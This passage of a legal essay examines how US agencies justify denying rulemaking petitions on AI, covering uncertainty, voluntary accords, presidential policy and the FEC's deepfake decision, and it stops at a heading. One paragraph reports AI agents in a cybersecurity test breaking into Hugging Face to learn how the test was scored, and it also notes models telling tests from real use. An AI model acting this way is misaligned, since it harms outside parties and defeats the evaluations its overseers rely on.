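Another version of the argument is that the agency is already working on the problem. This argument succeeded in a case about the North Atlantic right whale, a species with about 300 members left. Ship collisions caused more than half of its known human-caused deaths. In 2004, the National Marine Fisheries Service began work on speed limits for ships. In May 2005, conservation groups petitioned for an emergency limit of 12 knots near major East Coast ports. The Service refused that September, arguing that a separate rule would duplicate its work, take resources from the broader plan and cut short public comment. It promised specific measures "in the coming months."

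In *Defenders of Wildlife v. Gutierrez* (2008), Chief Judge Sentelle upheld the refusal. The Service was holding public meetings and preparing an environmental study when it refused, so the record supported its claim that a fuller rule was on the way. By June 2008 it still had not issued that rule, although it had told the trial court to expect one a year earlier. Sentelle acknowledged that the delay might cast doubt on the Service's reasoning but declined to consider it, because a court reviews a denial on the record the agency had when it decided.

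The Service had objected to acting in "piecemeal fashion," much as the EPA had in 2003. The objection succeeded for the Service but not for the EPA, probably because the Service was actually writing the comprehensive rule it said it preferred. The Commerce Department could not credibly make the same argument about AI by citing its 2024 proposal to deny a petition for a reporting rule, because it has apparently stopped writing the rule it proposed.

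The Service issued its speed limits in October 2008, three years after the refusal. Conservation groups later asked for an emergency rule that copied the agency's proposal to extend the limits to smaller boats. The agency refused while that proposal was still unfinished, according to Defenders of Wildlife's *Denial Follows Senate Rider Delaying Lobster Entanglement Protections*. It withdrew the proposal in January 2025. A petitioner who hears that a better rule is coming should note the promised date and file again if the agency misses it. The agency would then have to answer on a new record that included the missed date.

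### Uncertain evidence

An agency that cites uncertainty has to say what is uncertain and why that justifies waiting. The best recent support for waiting is FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project (2021), though the case supports acting under uncertainty as much as declining to act. The Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission relax its media-ownership rules even though the Commission had only sparse data on how the change would affect ownership by women and minorities. The Court held that the Commission could make a reasonable prediction from the data it had, and that the APA does not generally require agencies to conduct their own studies.

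At the end of 2026, an agency considering advanced AI would find evidence that points in different directions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supports the claim that much is unknown. It reports that evidence about AI risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. It also warns that waiting for conclusive evidence could leave society vulnerable. An agency that cites the report's doubts to justify waiting could not fairly omit this warning.

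The best evidence for waiting is probably a randomized trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic material. Some could use AI chatbots, while the others had only the internet. About 5.2 percent of the chatbot group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, so the trial found no benefit on its main measure.

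A challenger would point out that those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The chatbot group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, with models that developers have since surpassed. It would support a decision not to regulate those models over the risk that they help novices cause biological harm, but it would be weak support for a refusal that concerned the models of late 2026 or the help that models give trained scientists.

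The Hugging Face incident is much harder for an agency to dismiss. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic later confirmed that its models had done the same three times, according to Fortune (2026).

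After these incidents, an agency could not reasonably claim that the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions was only theoretical. It could still argue that the incidents do not show how often this happens outside tests or how much harm it is likely to cause. Under section 18, the FTC could add that a few incidents at two companies are not the "widespread pattern" a rule requires. A petitioner would answer that the relevant practice is running dangerous tests without adequate containment, and that the agency could ask the other developers how common this is.

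The trial and the incident concern different risks, so an agency cannot combine them into a general claim that the science is unsettled. It has to discuss the risk raised in the petition. For some petitions, the scientific doubts are irrelevant. To require that companies describe their safety tests accurately, the FTC does not need to know how likely loss of control is.

An explanation based on uncertainty is much stronger if the agency is working to reduce that uncertainty. The FTC's study of companion chatbots is an example. *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Ferguson expected the study to give lawmakers empirical evidence and to inform the agency's enforcement. The FTC could reasonably tell someone who wanted a rule on those chatbots to wait for the results, but not someone who wanted a rule on frontier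 models, unless the study covered them too.

### A worked illustration of the value of waiting

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence arrives before too much of the harm becomes irreversible. The following example uses invented numbers, and courts do not require agencies to do this calculation.

Suppose that a rule costs 40 and would prevent a harm of 100, but there is only a 0.5 probability that the harm is real. An agency that acts now pays 40 either way. If it waits, it learns the truth, but a share d of any real harm becomes irreversible in the meantime. If the harm turns out not to be real, waiting costs nothing. If it is real, the agency pays 40 for the rule and also bears 100d in damage that it can no longer prevent. The expected cost of waiting is:

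0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (40 + 100d) = 20 + 50d

This is below 40 only if d is below 0.4, so waiting is worthwhile only if less than 40 percent of the harm becomes irreversible.

Now suppose the agency learns nothing by waiting. If it later writes the rule anyway, the expected cost is 40 + 50d, which is worse than the 40 from acting now if any of the harm becomes irreversible. If it abandons the rule instead, the expected harm is 50, which is also worse than 40.

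| Share of the harm that becomes irreversible (d) | Act now | Wait and learn the truth | Wait, learn nothing, then write the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 25 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 35 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 45 | 65 |

Small changes to the assumptions can make waiting less attractive. The threshold for d falls from 0.4 to 0.2 if waiting has only an even chance of revealing the truth. It also falls to 0.2 if the agency could learn the truth with the rule in place and recover half of the rule's cost by repealing it if it proved unnecessary. The usual argument for waiting depends on rules being hard to undo, which they often are, but some are easier to undo than others.

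An agency can also learn by issuing a modest rule. If a reporting requirement cost 5 and revealed the truth, the total expected cost would be 25 + 50d, which is less than the cost of the full rule if d is below 0.3. Such a requirement would be especially useful when the agency would otherwise learn nothing. The Commerce Department's stalled proposal was a measure of this kind. An agency that refuses even to collect information therefore has a harder time arguing that it is waiting for more information.

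The calculation leaves out much, including who bears the costs and how bad the worst outcomes are. But it shows what an agency that wants to wait should explain: what it expects to learn, by when, and how much of the harm it could still prevent at that point.

### Slow harms and sudden ones

Greenhouse gases come from millions of sources and do their damage over decades. Some AI harms are similarly diffuse and slow. If companies use AI to charge some customers more or reject tenants unfairly, each person may lose only a little and never learn why. An agency can often correct these practices later and sometimes obtain refunds, so d may be small over a year or two.

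But slow harms do not always justify waiting, because an agency may learn little from them. People who do not know that an algorithm has affected them will not complain, so an agency that relies on complaints could wait for years without learning how common the problem is. Its waiting would resemble the last column of the table. An agency can avoid this by demanding data from companies, as the FTC is preparing to do on personalized pricing.

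The Hugging Face break-in was sudden and traceable. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and by July 20 OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible. Investigators published detailed reports within six weeks. Regulators learn a lot quickly from an incident like this, and the damage may be limited enough to repair. But once an agency has learned from the incident, it cannot keep citing the same uncertainty and needs a better reason to wait.

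The argument for waiting is weakest for harms that are both sudden and irreversible. If someone used an AI system to help release a dangerous pathogen, the agency might quickly identify the system, but that would not help the people already infected. Waiting for proof from an actual disaster means accepting a d close to 1. The agency can still decide that the probability is too low or the rule too costly, but it should say so instead of saying it is waiting for evidence. Attacks with open models are also harder to investigate, because anyone can run the models and an investigator may never find out who did.

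An agency would therefore be wrong to justify a general policy of waiting by saying that AI harms develop gradually. Many do, including many that agencies already handle, but harms from loss of control or deliberate misuse may not.

### Voluntary action by companies

Unlike the EPA in 2003, the FTC could make some use of companies' voluntary efforts. It could argue that these efforts make a harmful practice less common and a rule less necessary, but it would need evidence that the improvements were real.

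#### The White House accord

An agency would now probably cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. The accord is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of protection:

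- They will monitor their models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keep the models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will check them too.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the controls and receive reports.

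The accord creates no new law. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it also does not establish a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) claims that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter requirements, but an agency that relied on the accord would still have to answer her question.

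The Consumer Product Safety Act's conditions for relying on a voluntary standard, adequate protection and likely compliance, are a useful test even for agencies the Act does not bind. The accord's page of commitments does not show that the companies' controls are adequate, and a few months is too short to tell whether they will comply. The accord also does not cover developers that did not sign it. Published audits might make it a much better reason for declining to write a rule by late 2027.

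Unlike other agencies, the FTC could argue that the accord gives it commitments to enforce under section 5, because it has long treated broken public promises as deceptive. This would work best for specific promises, such as hiring an external auditor, because a company that promised only to monitor its models could do so badly and still argue that it had kept its word.

#### The undisclosed review framework

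The federal government also has a voluntary program for reviewing new models, but the public has not been able to read its terms. An executive order of June 2, 2026 invited developers to give agencies up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, for cybersecurity tests and discussions about secure deployment, according to Austin and Barsky's *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*. Fortune reports that the order expressly rejects any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The Next Web describes this as a retreat from an earlier plan for a mandatory 90-day review.

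The White House finished the framework by early August but did not publish it. The order classifies the capability tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People briefed on the framework said it excluded open models and did not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities that would bring a closed model within it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

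Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for agency records unless an exemption applies. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using. On September 1, the group sued two White House offices, the Treasury Department and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau in the federal district court in Washington (Protect Democracy, 2026). TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety framework* reports that a White House spokesperson said being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

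In September the group narrowed its request as part of an agreement with the government, but on October 30 the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of withheld records, which total 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework, dated July 31, and a draft executive order from May, the only record the government identified as covering its legal authority. The other 28 are mostly emails to AI companies identifying which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model. The government claimed exemptions for national security, confidential business information and internal deliberation, among others. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on those claims by November 6.

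The lawsuit can make the government release records, but it cannot make an agency write a rule. The lawsuit matters because an agency might refuse a petition on the ground that the framework already deals with the risk. A court reviewing the refusal would look at the petition, any comments and the agency's explanation. If none of these described the framework, the court could not tell whether it was relevant to the problem.

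There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy because, as The Next Web notes, publishing the review criteria would show sophisticated adversaries what the government does and does not check. But this does not obviously justify withholding the program's legal basis. An agency that wanted to rely on the framework could publish a summary and perhaps offer to show the judge the classified parts in private. Even then, a national security review of closed models would not answer a petition about open models or about what companies tell consumers.

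### Waiting for Congress

An agency might also prefer to leave advanced AI to Congress. An agency with discretion over whether to act can reasonably consider that a new law might soon replace its rule and waste the effort of everyone who had prepared to comply. This reason is stronger when a particular bill is close to passing and addresses the same issues as the petition.

Waiting for Congress is not a valid reason if the existing statute requires the agency to act. In re Aiken County (2013) concerned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decision to stop reviewing an application for a nuclear-waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. A statute required the Commission to review and decide on the application within three years. The Commission said Congress had not given it enough money to finish and seemed unlikely to provide more. The D.C. Circuit ordered it to resume work with the roughly $11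 million it had left, because an agency may not disregard a legal duty based on a guess about what Congress will do next.

Most AI petitions invoke statutes that say an agency "may" regulate, not that it must, so Aiken County would not control the outcome. A court would still expect the agency to explain why the possibility of new legislation justifies not using the authority it already has. Members of Congress introduce AI bills all the time, and most never become law, so if a pending bill alone were enough, an agency could always refuse.

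This argument is not strong at the end of 2026. As of November, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had not agreed on its text. The White House published its own legislative framework, which would override state AI laws and avoid creating new regulatory bodies. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a database entry based on a copy from July, lists the framework as proposed, not enacted. When a new Congress begins in January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bills.

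The executive branch has also made it harder for Congress to act on good information by withholding its model-review framework. In September, a coalition asked the White House to publish the framework because lawmakers needed it for their own work on AI. The letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that the administration can help lead the debate only if it shares its own plans for oversight. A challenger could ask why an administration that wants Congress to decide is withholding those plans. Withholding them would not make an agency's refusal to regulate unlawful, but it would make leaving the decision to Congress a less convincing reason for that refusal.

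In her defense of agency prudence, Jacobs would let an agency consider political consequences when it decides whether and when to take up a question, but not when it decides how to answer it. In return, she thinks courts should encourage agencies to be open about why they are waiting. She accepts that some agencies will wait for bad reasons, but she prefers this to having courts sharply limit agencies' freedom to wait.

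The consequences of that choice depend on the harm. An agency that wrongly waits a year can usually remedy a minor consumer problem, but it may have no remedy once someone has copied a dangerous model's weights. Jacobs's approach would be easier to accept for severe risks if the agency set a date for reconsidering. It could, for example, decline a petition in January 2027, name the bill it was waiting for, and commit to decide by the end of the year if Congress had not acted.

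### Presidential policy

Courts accept that a new president can change an agency's priorities. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court said that a judge may not set aside a policy decision solely because politics or an administration's priorities influenced it. But the Commerce Department lost. It had claimed that it needed a citizenship question on the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, and the Court concluded from the record that this reason was a pretext. An agency may therefore acknowledge the President's influence, but it still needs a genuine reason that the statute allows.

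President Trump's orders give agencies several policies to cite. In January 2025 he made American dominance in AI the government's aim and ordered a review of the actions agencies had taken under President Biden's AI order. Later that month he signed the ten-for-one order, which requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. In December 2025 he called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

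These orders cannot cancel a duty that Congress imposed, and each requires agencies to apply it consistently with the law. The ten-for-one order is a particularly poor reason for refusing an AI rule, because the difficulty of finding ten unrelated rules to repeal has nothing to do with the danger of AI. An agency could perhaps argue that the search would take up staff time, but that is an argument about resources and would need figures to support it. No court has settled how far such an order can justify inaction. Public Citizen challenged a similar two-for-one order from 2017, but a federal district court ended the case because the challengers had not shown standing.

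The orders are also less hostile to regulation than an agency might claim. The December order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The June 2026 order expanded national security oversight, though only on a voluntary basis. In September 2025, the White House's science office published a Federal Register notice asking the public which rules were holding AI back. In it, the office wrote that the benefits of AI could not come from "complete de-regulation" and that public trust would depend on suitable policies, including some regulation. If an agency refused to issue a modest disclosure rule on the grounds that presidential policy ruled out AI regulation, a challenger could quote that notice.

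One recent initiative gives agencies a better reason to wait briefly. On October 4, the President announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring. The report would therefore be due by the beginning of February 2027. An agency could tell a petitioner that it wanted to read the report first and would decide by a stated date soon afterwards. This would be much easier to defend than an open-ended reference to the President's priorities, provided the report covered the risk in the petition and the agency kept to the date.

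The FTC has come closest to treating presidential policy as a reason in itself. When it set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, it cited the President's AI Action Plan, which required agencies to roll back rules and decisions that hindered AI innovation, Bloomberg Law reports. A month later, Mufarrige said there was "no appetite" for AI rules. He also said the agency had ideas for other rules but would write fewer than under President Biden.

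If the FTC refused an AI petition by citing a lack of appetite, it would have trouble defending the decision, because that reason doesn't address whether a practice injures consumers or whether a rule would help them. Mufarrige's remark could also undermine a later claim that the FTC was too busy, because he singled out AI while leaving room for other subjects. However, a bureau director's remark would be weak evidence by itself.

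The Commission could follow the same policy and still give a lawful reason for refusing. It could estimate what a particular rule would cost AI users and smaller developers, compare that with the injury described in the petition, and explain why it thought the rule would do more harm than good. The President's preference might have led it to examine the costs so closely, but its decision would rest on effects that the FTC Act makes relevant. A court could disagree with the estimate and still uphold the refusal.

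## Judging the written explanation: the FEC and AI deepfakes

An agency with a lawful reason for waiting still has to put that reason in writing. The FEC's 2024 refusal to make a rule on AI deepfakes shows how much the wording can matter. The Commission published a short official explanation, and its chairman published a much longer one of his own, with several reasons that are not in the official one.

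### What a denial must contain

Section 555(e) asks for very little, usually no more than a "brief statement of the grounds for denial."

Courts expect somewhat more when they apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The agency has to answer the petition's main points, though not every argument, and understand its statute correctly. The record is usually short, so a judge can easily compare the petition with the agency's answer.

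### Why "extremely limited" review sometimes matters

Under the "extremely limited" review described in Massachusetts v. EPA, courts mostly defer to an agency's choice of priorities. They defer much less when the agency makes a factual claim without evidence or misreads the statute, because a judge can check both. Agencies lost two D.C. Circuit cases for these reasons.

#### American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng

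In *American Horse Protection Association, Inc. v. Lyng*, Judge Williams (1987) reviewed the Agriculture Department's refusal to tighten its rules against soring horses. The rules banned any device that made a horse sore, but their specific limits covered only heavier equipment, such as chains of more than eight or ten ounces. When the department issued the rules in 1979, it said it would consider banning all such devices if soring continued. It had also commissioned a study at Auburn University, which found that ten-ounce chains caused lesions and bleeding, while chains of six ounces or less did no harm.

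By 1982 the department's staff had drafted stricter rules, but officials held them back to give the industry a chance to regulate itself. In 1984 an official admitted in a letter to the association that there was an "apparent inconsistency" between the existing rules, the law and the Auburn research. The department still did nothing, and the association sued. In court, the department offered an affidavit from the same official, who said he had reviewed the studies and believed the current rules were the most effective way to enforce the Act.

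Williams found this insufficient because the official gave no facts or policy reasons connecting the studies to his conclusion. The official had also written the affidavit for the lawsuit. The department's 1982 reason, giving self-regulation a chance, was "too stale" by 1984. Williams also suspected that the department had misunderstood its job. Its lawyers seemed to think Congress had wanted a compromise between the horses' welfare and the trainers' wish for a showy gait, when Congress had plainly set out to end soring.

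The opinion also helps petitioners with new evidence. Courts review a refusal more closely when the facts behind an earlier decision have changed radically. Williams quoted an older case that applied this principle to decisions not to make a rule as well as to existing rules. Someone whose petition on AI failed in 2024 could therefore file again and argue that the agency's factual premise is no longer true.

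#### Flyers Rights v. FAA

In 2015 Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, asked the FAA to set minimum seat sizes. It presented evidence that the average distance between rows in economy class had fallen from 35 inches to 31, and to 28 on some planes, while passengers had grown larger. The group feared that these changes would slow emergency evacuations.

The FAA refused, claiming that seat spacing did not affect evacuation and that airlines' seating had passed tests at 28 and 29 inches. It cited no studies until Flyers Rights asked for them. Judge Millett (2017), in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration*, found that the studies the FAA then listed did not examine seat size. The FAA had kept the successful tests out of the record as "proprietary," and its lawyer did not know whether those tests had included larger passengers.

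The FAA argued that seat size was unimportant because the studies did not mention it. Millett compared this to concluding that brushing has no effect on cavities because a study of sugar and tooth decay did not record brushing. She wrote of the missing tests, "We cannot affirm the sufficiency of what we cannot see." An agency may sometimes keep confidential business information out of the public record, but the FAA had not offered the court a redacted or sealed version of the tests.

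Flyers Rights lost its challenge to the FAA's refusal to regulate comfort and routine health, which the court accepted as a judgment about effort and resources, according to Justia's *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA* (2017). The denial was unlawful only on safety, where the FAA had made a factual claim that it could not support.

The opinion matters for AI in two ways. First, Millett held that when a petition exposes a "plausible life-and-death safety concern," the agency must reasonably address it, which suggests that an agency owes a fuller answer when the petition documents a graver risk. Second, much of the evidence on AI safety consists of developers' confidential test results. An agency that refused a petition because those results were good would be in the FAA's position, unless it published a summary or gave the judges the results under seal.

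Neither decision directly brought the challengers a rule. The FAA refused again in July 2018, this time saying it had no evidence that a typical passenger would need more than a couple of seconds to leave a seat, according to Fortune's *FAA Says It Won't Regulate Seat Size or Legroom* (2018). The Agriculture Department denied the horse association's petition a second time, and by 1988 the two sides were back in court, according to a case text from the Animal Legal & Historical Center.

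### The Chenery rule

Williams distrusted the affidavit in the horse case partly because of a rule from the Supreme Court's decisions in SEC v. Chenery.

The managers of a utility company had bought its preferred stock while the SEC was considering a plan to reorganize the company. The SEC refused to let them share in the new company on the same terms as other preferred stockholders, based on what it took to be judge-made rules about managers' duties. In 1943 the Supreme Court decided that those rules did not forbid the purchases. The government argued that the SEC's experience with reorganizations justified the order anyway, but the Court would not consider that argument because the SEC had not relied on it when it decided. The SEC then issued much the same order with a new explanation based on its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

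This is the source of the rule that only the agency's own reasons count, which the Court also applied in State Farm. The rule rests on the idea that Congress gave the choice to the agency, not to judges or government lawyers. The agency remains free to decide again and explain itself properly.

The rule has exceptions. A court may uphold a decision that the agency explained unclearly if the court can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning, as the Supreme Court noted in State Farm. It may also uphold a decision that the law required, even if the agency gave a different reason, because sending the matter back would change nothing. The Supreme Court applied this second exception in Morgan Stanley v. Public Utility District No. 1 (2008), and it matters for the FEC.

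### Two petitions and a compromise

The deepfake petitions concerned section 30124 of the Federal Election Campaign Act. The section bars federal candidates, and anyone working for them, from fraudulently misrepresenting themselves as speaking or acting "for or on behalf of" another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. A separate part bars anyone from impersonating a campaign in this way to raise money.

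The FEC received Public Citizen's first petition on May 16, 2023, according to Common Dreams' *FEC Rejects Public Citizen Petition to Regulate Political Deepfakes*. The group wanted the Commission to specify, in a regulation or in guidance, that section 30124 covers deliberately false AI content about an opponent. On June 22, the six commissioners split 3–3 along party lines on whether to invite public comments, and one member of each party doubted the agency's authority over AI (Gersony, 2023, *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content*). The FEC (2023) announced only that the proposal had not received the required four votes.

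Such a deadlock is hard to challenge because no majority has adopted any reasons. In another Public Citizen case, the D.C. Circuit held in 2016 that a 2–2 deadlock at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission was not agency action.

Public Citizen filed again on July 13, 2023. This time the commissioners agreed unanimously to invite comments, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Seeks Comment on AI Petition After Earlier Deadlock* (2023), and they received more than 2,000. One came from 52 members of Congress who supported a rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024).

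A year later, the three Republican commissioners proposed a denial. Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor (2024), in *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)*, argued mainly that the Commission lacked the power to make the rule. They added that it had no technical expertise and had seen little evidence of harm. Dickerson and Trainor then worked out a compromise with two Democrats, Dara Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard. It combined a much shorter denial with an interpretive rule, which is a published statement of how an agency reads the law.

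The Commission voted on September 19, 2024. Torchinsky and Roberts (2024), in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, report a vote of 3–1, with two abstentions, against opening a rulemaking, followed by votes of 5–1 for the denial and the interpretive rule. Three votes are too few for the Commission to act, so the official explanation is the compromise text that five members approved. Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, cast the only vote against it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024).

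### The official notice, line by line

Most of the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) describes the statute, the petition and the comments. The reasoning takes four sentences, which make these points:

1. The Commission has discretion over whether to open a rulemaking. This is correct, but any agency could write it in any denial. In a footnote the Commission lists five considerations from its own regulations: its authority, policy, the merits of deciding case by case, the need for a change in the statute, and resources. It doesn't work through them, as the Republicans' draft had. The regulation says that a decision "may include" these considerations, so leaving them out probably breaks no rule.
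2. Public Citizen wants an interpretation of the statute specifically for AI. This is only half right. The group did want a rule that named AI, but it argued that the existing ban already covered a certain kind of fake and that the Commission should tell candidates so.
3. The statute is "technology neutral" and applies to every means of committing "the specified fraud," including AI. This is true, but it was hardly in dispute. Dickerson had made the same point a year earlier, when he said that it "shouldn't matter how the fraud is accomplished," according to Roll Call's *Effort to regulate ‘deepfake’ political ads moves forward* (2023). The real disagreement was over what the specified fraud is.
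4. "Accordingly," the Commission will not start a rulemaking "at this time" and will apply the statute case by case. The first word carries most of the argument. A ban that covers every technology could still benefit from a rule that explains what it forbids, and the Commission did not say why individual cases would explain it better.

The Commission could have defended the last point. The Supreme Court's 1947 Chenery decision left the choice between general rules and individual cases mostly to agencies. Campaign fakes also range from crude jokes to careful forgeries, and an agency might sensibly want to see some before writing a rule. But the Commission did not make this argument in the notice.

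### The question the Commission left open

In an example from Public Citizen's *Comment to FEC*, Candidate Jones posts a realistic fake video of Candidate Smith saying that the sun revolves around the earth. The post makes clear that Jones published it. Has Jones broken the law?

Public Citizen thinks that by faking a video of Smith speaking, Jones has spoken "for" Smith. In its view, putting Jones's name on the post does not cure the deception, because voters will still believe that Smith said those words. Only a label saying the video is fake would cure it.

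Chairman Cooksey takes the opposite view in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition*. Section 30124 forbids pretending to act with another campaign's authority, and an ad that openly names its real source does not do that, even if it invents an opponent's words. He considers inventing words closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts.

Each side has some precedent. The Commission once found no violation in a satirical mailer that attributed false statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified who had really sent it. But when it wrote its current regulation in 2002, it gave the example of a candidate who violates the rule by distributing damaging letters falsely attributed to an opponent. It also found reason to believe that a Republican House campaign had broken the law by sending a letter on the letterhead of the Orange County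 Democrats, with a disclaimer in very small print on the back flap of the envelope. An anonymous deepfake looks a lot like a forged letter. Jones's video falls somewhere between the forged letter and the mailer, and the old cases do not settle whether it is a violation.

The FEC's interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), does not settle the question either. It restates the statutory test, which is whether someone fraudulently holds himself out as acting for another candidate. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* points out that the Commission did not specify whether a false depiction of a candidate's words or actions counts. The rule also binds neither the Commission nor the public, so a candidate could not safely rely on it even if it were clearer.

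Supporters of the compromise read it differently. Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024) wrote in *Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124* that it "provides the sought-after clarity." Cooksey voted for the same text although he believed the statute does not cover most of what worried Public Citizen. In Public Citizen's *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, co-president Robert Weissman complained that the Commission had resolved a question "that was never in doubt," but he was glad that it had at least left the real one open. If people who disagree about Jones's video can all accept the text, it probably does not settle their disagreement.

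Weintraub thought the Commission could have done more within its limited powers. The Regulatory Review reports that she wanted it to explain how to recognize a fraudulent misrepresentation, what effect a disclaimer has, and whether a deepfake must be "deliberately deceptive" to break the law.

The government has a reasonable reply. Public Citizen asked the Commission to clarify that the law "applies to deliberately deceptive AI-produced content," and the Commission confirmed that the law applies to AI. A deferential judge might accept that as an answer. This reply would have been harder to make if Public Citizen had described Jones's video in the petition itself and asked for a yes or no answer.

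### Testing the chairman's reasons

Cooksey's ten-page concurrence is a much better explanation than the notice, in that he engages with the comments and says what he thinks the law means. The table compares the reasons in the Republicans' August draft, the official notice and the concurrence.

| Reason for refusing | August draft | Official notice | Cooksey's concurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statute already covers fraud by any technology | No | Yes | Yes, within its narrow scope |
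| Individual cases are preferable | Yes | Yes, unexplained | Yes, because campaigns have used little AI |
| The Commission lacks authority | Yes, as the main reason | No | Yes, as the main reason |
| It lacks expertise | Yes | No | Yes |
| There is little evidence of harm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Companies are already acting voluntarily | No | No | Yes |
| A rule would threaten free speech | Only as a view of some commenters | No | Yes |

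#### Authority

Cooksey has a strong argument against a general ban on deceptive AI ads, because the FEC may make only the rules that are "necessary to carry out" the Act, and the Act does not forbid lying in campaigns. According to Gersony, Dickerson said in June 2023 that the Commission had asked Congress to expand its jurisdiction, which suggests that the agency had long known about this gap in its authority.

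His argument is weaker against the rule that Public Citizen requested. That rule would have covered only candidates and their agents, as section 30124 does, and only fraudulent misrepresentation. But the group's wording helped him. It proposed to cover candidates who "fraudulently misrepresent other candidates," whereas the statute covers candidates who misrepresent themselves as acting for others. Public Citizen thus assumed that the statute reaches misrepresentation of other candidates, which was the question in dispute.

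He also pointed to bills in Congress that would give the FEC explicit power over AI ads. The EPA had made a similar argument in Massachusetts v. EPA and lost. The bills are also broader than the petition. Two would cover anyone who distributes certain deceptive AI content, and a third would require special disclaimers. They therefore do not show that Congress thought the FEC lacked power over a candidate who impersonates a rival.

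#### Expertise

The petition mainly required the FEC to know what counts as impersonating a candidate, which is within its expertise even though it employs lawyers and auditors rather than AI researchers. Cooksey worried that the Commission would have to separate unlawful fakes from parody and said it was "presently unprepared" for such questions. But it will have to answer the same questions in every individual case. Being unprepared is therefore a poor reason to decide case by case instead of writing a rule, unless the Commission expects to learn from the early cases.

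#### Evidence

Cooksey accepted that there had been a few well-known fakes but wrote that the concerns remained "for the most part, theoretical." That was a fair description of the Commission's caseload, since it had not yet received a request for advice or an enforcement matter that involved AI. But there was more evidence than he suggested. Public Citizen had cited AI images of Donald Trump hugging Dr. Anthony Fauci, which Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had posted, and fake audio clips that spread just before an election in Slovakia. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a cloned version of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary.

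Later events have weakened the claim further. In October 2025, the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an ad in which an AI-generated Senator Chuck Schumer spoke words he had really said, but only to a print reporter. A major party's campaign arm was now willing to openly publish a realistic fake of an opponent. However, the ban on damaging impersonation might not have covered the ad under any reading, because a party committee is not a candidate. None of these examples shows how many votes a fake can change, and Cooksey's caution is easier to defend on that question.

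Public Citizen's stronger objection concerns timing. In *FEC Should Reverse Dangerous Decision To Not Regulate Deepfakes*, Weissman called it "preposterous" to wait for fraud to occur and study it before preventing it. A fake released two days before an election can do its damage before anyone files a complaint, and a later fine won't change the result. Waiting for cases makes more sense for fakes that appear months before the election, when the victim has time to respond.

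#### Free speech

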